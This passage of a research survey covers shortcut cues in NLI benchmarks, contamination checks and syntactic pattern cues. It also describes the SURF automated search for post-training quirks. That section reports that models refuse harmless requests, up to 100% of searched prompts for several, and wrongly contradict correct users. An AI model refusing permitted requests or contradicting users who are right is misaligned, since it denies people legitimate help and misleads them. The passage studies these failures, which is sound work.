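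Every model that answers directly keeps much more of its accuracy on MNLI than on ANLI when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the difference comes from the datasets, since it appears in models of very different sizes. OLMo 3 is a good example because its two sizes were trained on the same data and have nearly the same R on MNLI.

Grok 4.7 is the exception, with similar R values on the two datasets. Reasoning may make a model depend less on MNLI's cues, but this evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task.

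On QNLI, the smaller of the two OLMo models scored 82.0% with no examples in the prompt, and the larger scored 88.5%. Five examples raised these scores to 87.0% and 91.0%, close to the 92% to 94% of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. The reported values of R imply an accuracy of 67% to 73% without nouns, only a little above the 63.9% that a RoBERTa classifier reached when Le Bras and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia sentence alone.

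Deleting words also makes models favor a single answer, which distorts raw accuracy. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs, and its R, computed from raw accuracy, was only 22. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, then picked the highest-scoring label. This raised R to 49. They could not apply the correction to Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which don't provide label scores, so R may be too low in those two rows.

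### A newer encoder

Large prompted models have not replaced encoders such as BERT, which take less compute to run. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned ModernBERT, an updated encoder published in 2025, on four GLUE tasks. Removing nouns affected it much as it affected RoBERTa. On the sentence-similarity task STS-B, ModernBERT's score fell from 89.2 to 53.1 and RoBERTa's from 89.9 to 55.8.

ModernBERT was more sensitive than RoBERTa to word order on the paraphrase task MRPC. Shuffling the words lowered its score by 20.2 points, compared with 12.9 for RoBERTa. Neither result tests word overlap directly, and the four tasks do not include QNLI.

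### Have the models already seen the tests?

MNLI and ANLI have been on the web for years, so a large model may have read the test pairs in pre-training. If it recognises a damaged pair from memory, its accuracy can't be used to tell whether it follows cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

To test whether Qwen3.8 had memorized the benchmarks, they first hid one word of a pair and asked the model to restore it. It succeeded 43% to 70% of the time on sentence-pair tasks, but word overlap can inflate this score, because the hidden word often occurred in the other sentence and the model could copy it. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the pair, success fell to between 23% and 35%, and no benchmark stood out.

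Second, they checked the probability that OLMo 3 32B assigned to the rarest words of each item. These probabilities were highest for the first two rounds of ANLI. Third, they searched the public pre-training data of OLMo 2, the model's predecessor, for 13-word sequences from the items.

| Text | Share found in the data |
|---|---|
| Premises, ANLI round 1 | 72% |
| Premises, ANLI round 2 | 71% |
| Premises, MNLI | 21% |
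| Long hypotheses, MNLI and ANLI | 1% to 4% |

The premises in ANLI's early rounds come from Wikipedia, which explains why so many of them appear in the models' training data. The hypotheses, which people wrote for the datasets, rarely appear there. The models had therefore read much of the source text but probably few of the test pairs.

The open models did no better when the premise was in their training data either. For each model, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared pairs whose premise was in the data with pairs whose premise was not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

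The search finds only exact copies, so it would miss test pairs in another format. It also doesn't address exposure to training sets. Developers often train models on large collections of labelled tasks, and Gupta and colleagues note that several of these include the training sets of entailment benchmarks. A model could learn MNLI's cues from the MNLI training set without ever seeing a test pair.

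### Pairs that no model has seen

To rule out memorization of the test pairs, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new ones. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the hypotheses. Half of the prompts followed MNLI's instructions and included MNLI examples. The other half prohibited well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs to check them, and 168 MNLI-style pairs and 148 pairs without the cues passed. Another 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

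| Text given to the models | Measure | MNLI style | Without known cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | accuracy (%) | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| Everything except nouns | R | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | R | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When the nouns were missing, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. Memory of the pairs can't explain this, so it is good evidence that the models can use cues in the hypothesis. The models were also highly accurate on complete pairs without those cues, which shows that they don't need the cues.

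The last row is weaker evidence than Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest. They argue that the MNLI-style pairs lose their advantage because the cue words are gone, but keeping only nouns and verbs also turns "The differential will not grow" into "differential will grow", which means the opposite. A careful reader would get that pair wrong too. Negation occurs in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the others, so the MNLI-style pairs would lose their advantage even with a model that used "not" correctly.

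Language models also appear to exaggerate a dataset's cues when they imitate it. A simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI labeled 65.5% of the new MNLI-style pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% of the pairs in MNLI itself.

The evidence from MNLI itself is mixed. When the nouns were missing, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly than on the rest, while GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on those pairs than on the rest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that GPT-4o and the other hosted models may be using cues that the classifier can't detect, such as word overlap, but they did not test this.

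### Knowledge can look like a cue

Large models also store many facts, which complicates partial-input tests. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from the yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, five large models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. On MNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% when given only the hypothesis.

A simple classifier trained on the BioASQ questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so obvious cues in the wording are unlikely to explain the result. The models had probably learned the answers in training. Success with only half of the input usually pointed to a flaw in the dataset when the models were small encoders, but with large models it may only show that their training data covered the subject.

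### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Newer work has found cues in the grammar of a prompt. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether a model associates a subject area with a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In one example, a trained model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence.

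Researchers built a training set of 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. For example, the pattern linking a place to its country was "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They fine-tuned OLMo 2 at three sizes, then scored each model on the usual pattern for each type of fact and on patterns from other types, with 1 as a perfect score.

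| Change to the wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Switching to another pattern roughly halved the score for both model sizes. The larger model did much better on paraphrases, but only within the usual subject area. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference, so the models made little use of what the sentence said about the two names.

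However, the training statements gave the models little basis for doing so. Each pattern links two things without specifying how they are connected. Apart from the names, the pattern was the only clue to whether the model should supply a country or a genre. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes learn such a cue when no better one is available, but it does not show how often ordinary training data create one.

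Shaib and colleagues tested existing models on public tasks. On E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, they compared prompt wordings associated with the task with wordings from elsewhere. With synonyms substituted in both, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.61 on the associated wordings and 0.46 on the others, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.84 and 0.81. They had no record of which wordings each model had trained on and inferred this from its performance, so some of the drop may come from selecting wordings this way.

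### Quirks from post-training data

After pre-training, developers train a model on many smaller datasets that teach it skills and behaviors such as following instructions, writing code and refusing harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models also learn accidental features of these datasets. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the answer was 13. The form of the question seems to have triggered a habit of correcting the user.

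Their search program, SURF, looks for such failures without access to the model's internals.

1. It draws up to five descriptions of a prompt from a large list, such as "contains technical content" or "restricts the response format".
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits them all, and the model under test answers it.
3. A second language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows a given fault, such as contradicting a user who is right.
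4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and draws their descriptions more often in the next round.

The weight of a description a is the sum of the scores of the saved prompts that used it:

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, over all saved prompts j that used a

A description behind two prompts that scored 73 and 91 would have a weight of 164. Each round produces about 360 prompts, and the search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds. The table shows how many of the 75 final prompts for each model and fault led to a clear failure.

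| Model | Needless code (%) | Wrongly contradicts the user (%) | Refuses a harmless request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

The program searched for prompts that cause failures, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. A figure of 100% means that the program found many such prompts. The failures are fairly stable under rewording, though. Murray and colleagues rewrote each of the top 45 prompts from nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most of the searches, the average failure rate was still in the tens of per cent.

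To find the causes, they examined Tülu 3, whose training data are public, and traced many of its failures to patterns in those data. The mechanism resembles that of word overlap in MNLI, but counterexamples are harder to specify because an entailment pair has a correct label, while nobody has written down exactly when a model should produce code or disagree.

### One correct answer or consistent answers

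If a model's answer depends on a surface feature, changing that feature should sometimes make the model fail. Contrast sets test for this with small groups of slightly different items, and a group counts as correct only if the model gets every item right. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on most of the tasks, on such sets. It did much worse on whole groups than on the original items alone, and asking it to reason step by step did not help on any of the sets.

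The strongest models of late 2026 have a smaller gap of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

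Most of that gap could arise without any cue. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random would get all four variants right in 88.5% (0.97⁴) of the families. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam provides little evidence about matching words in text. Connecting such failures to a cue would require variants that differ in that cue and in as little else as possible.
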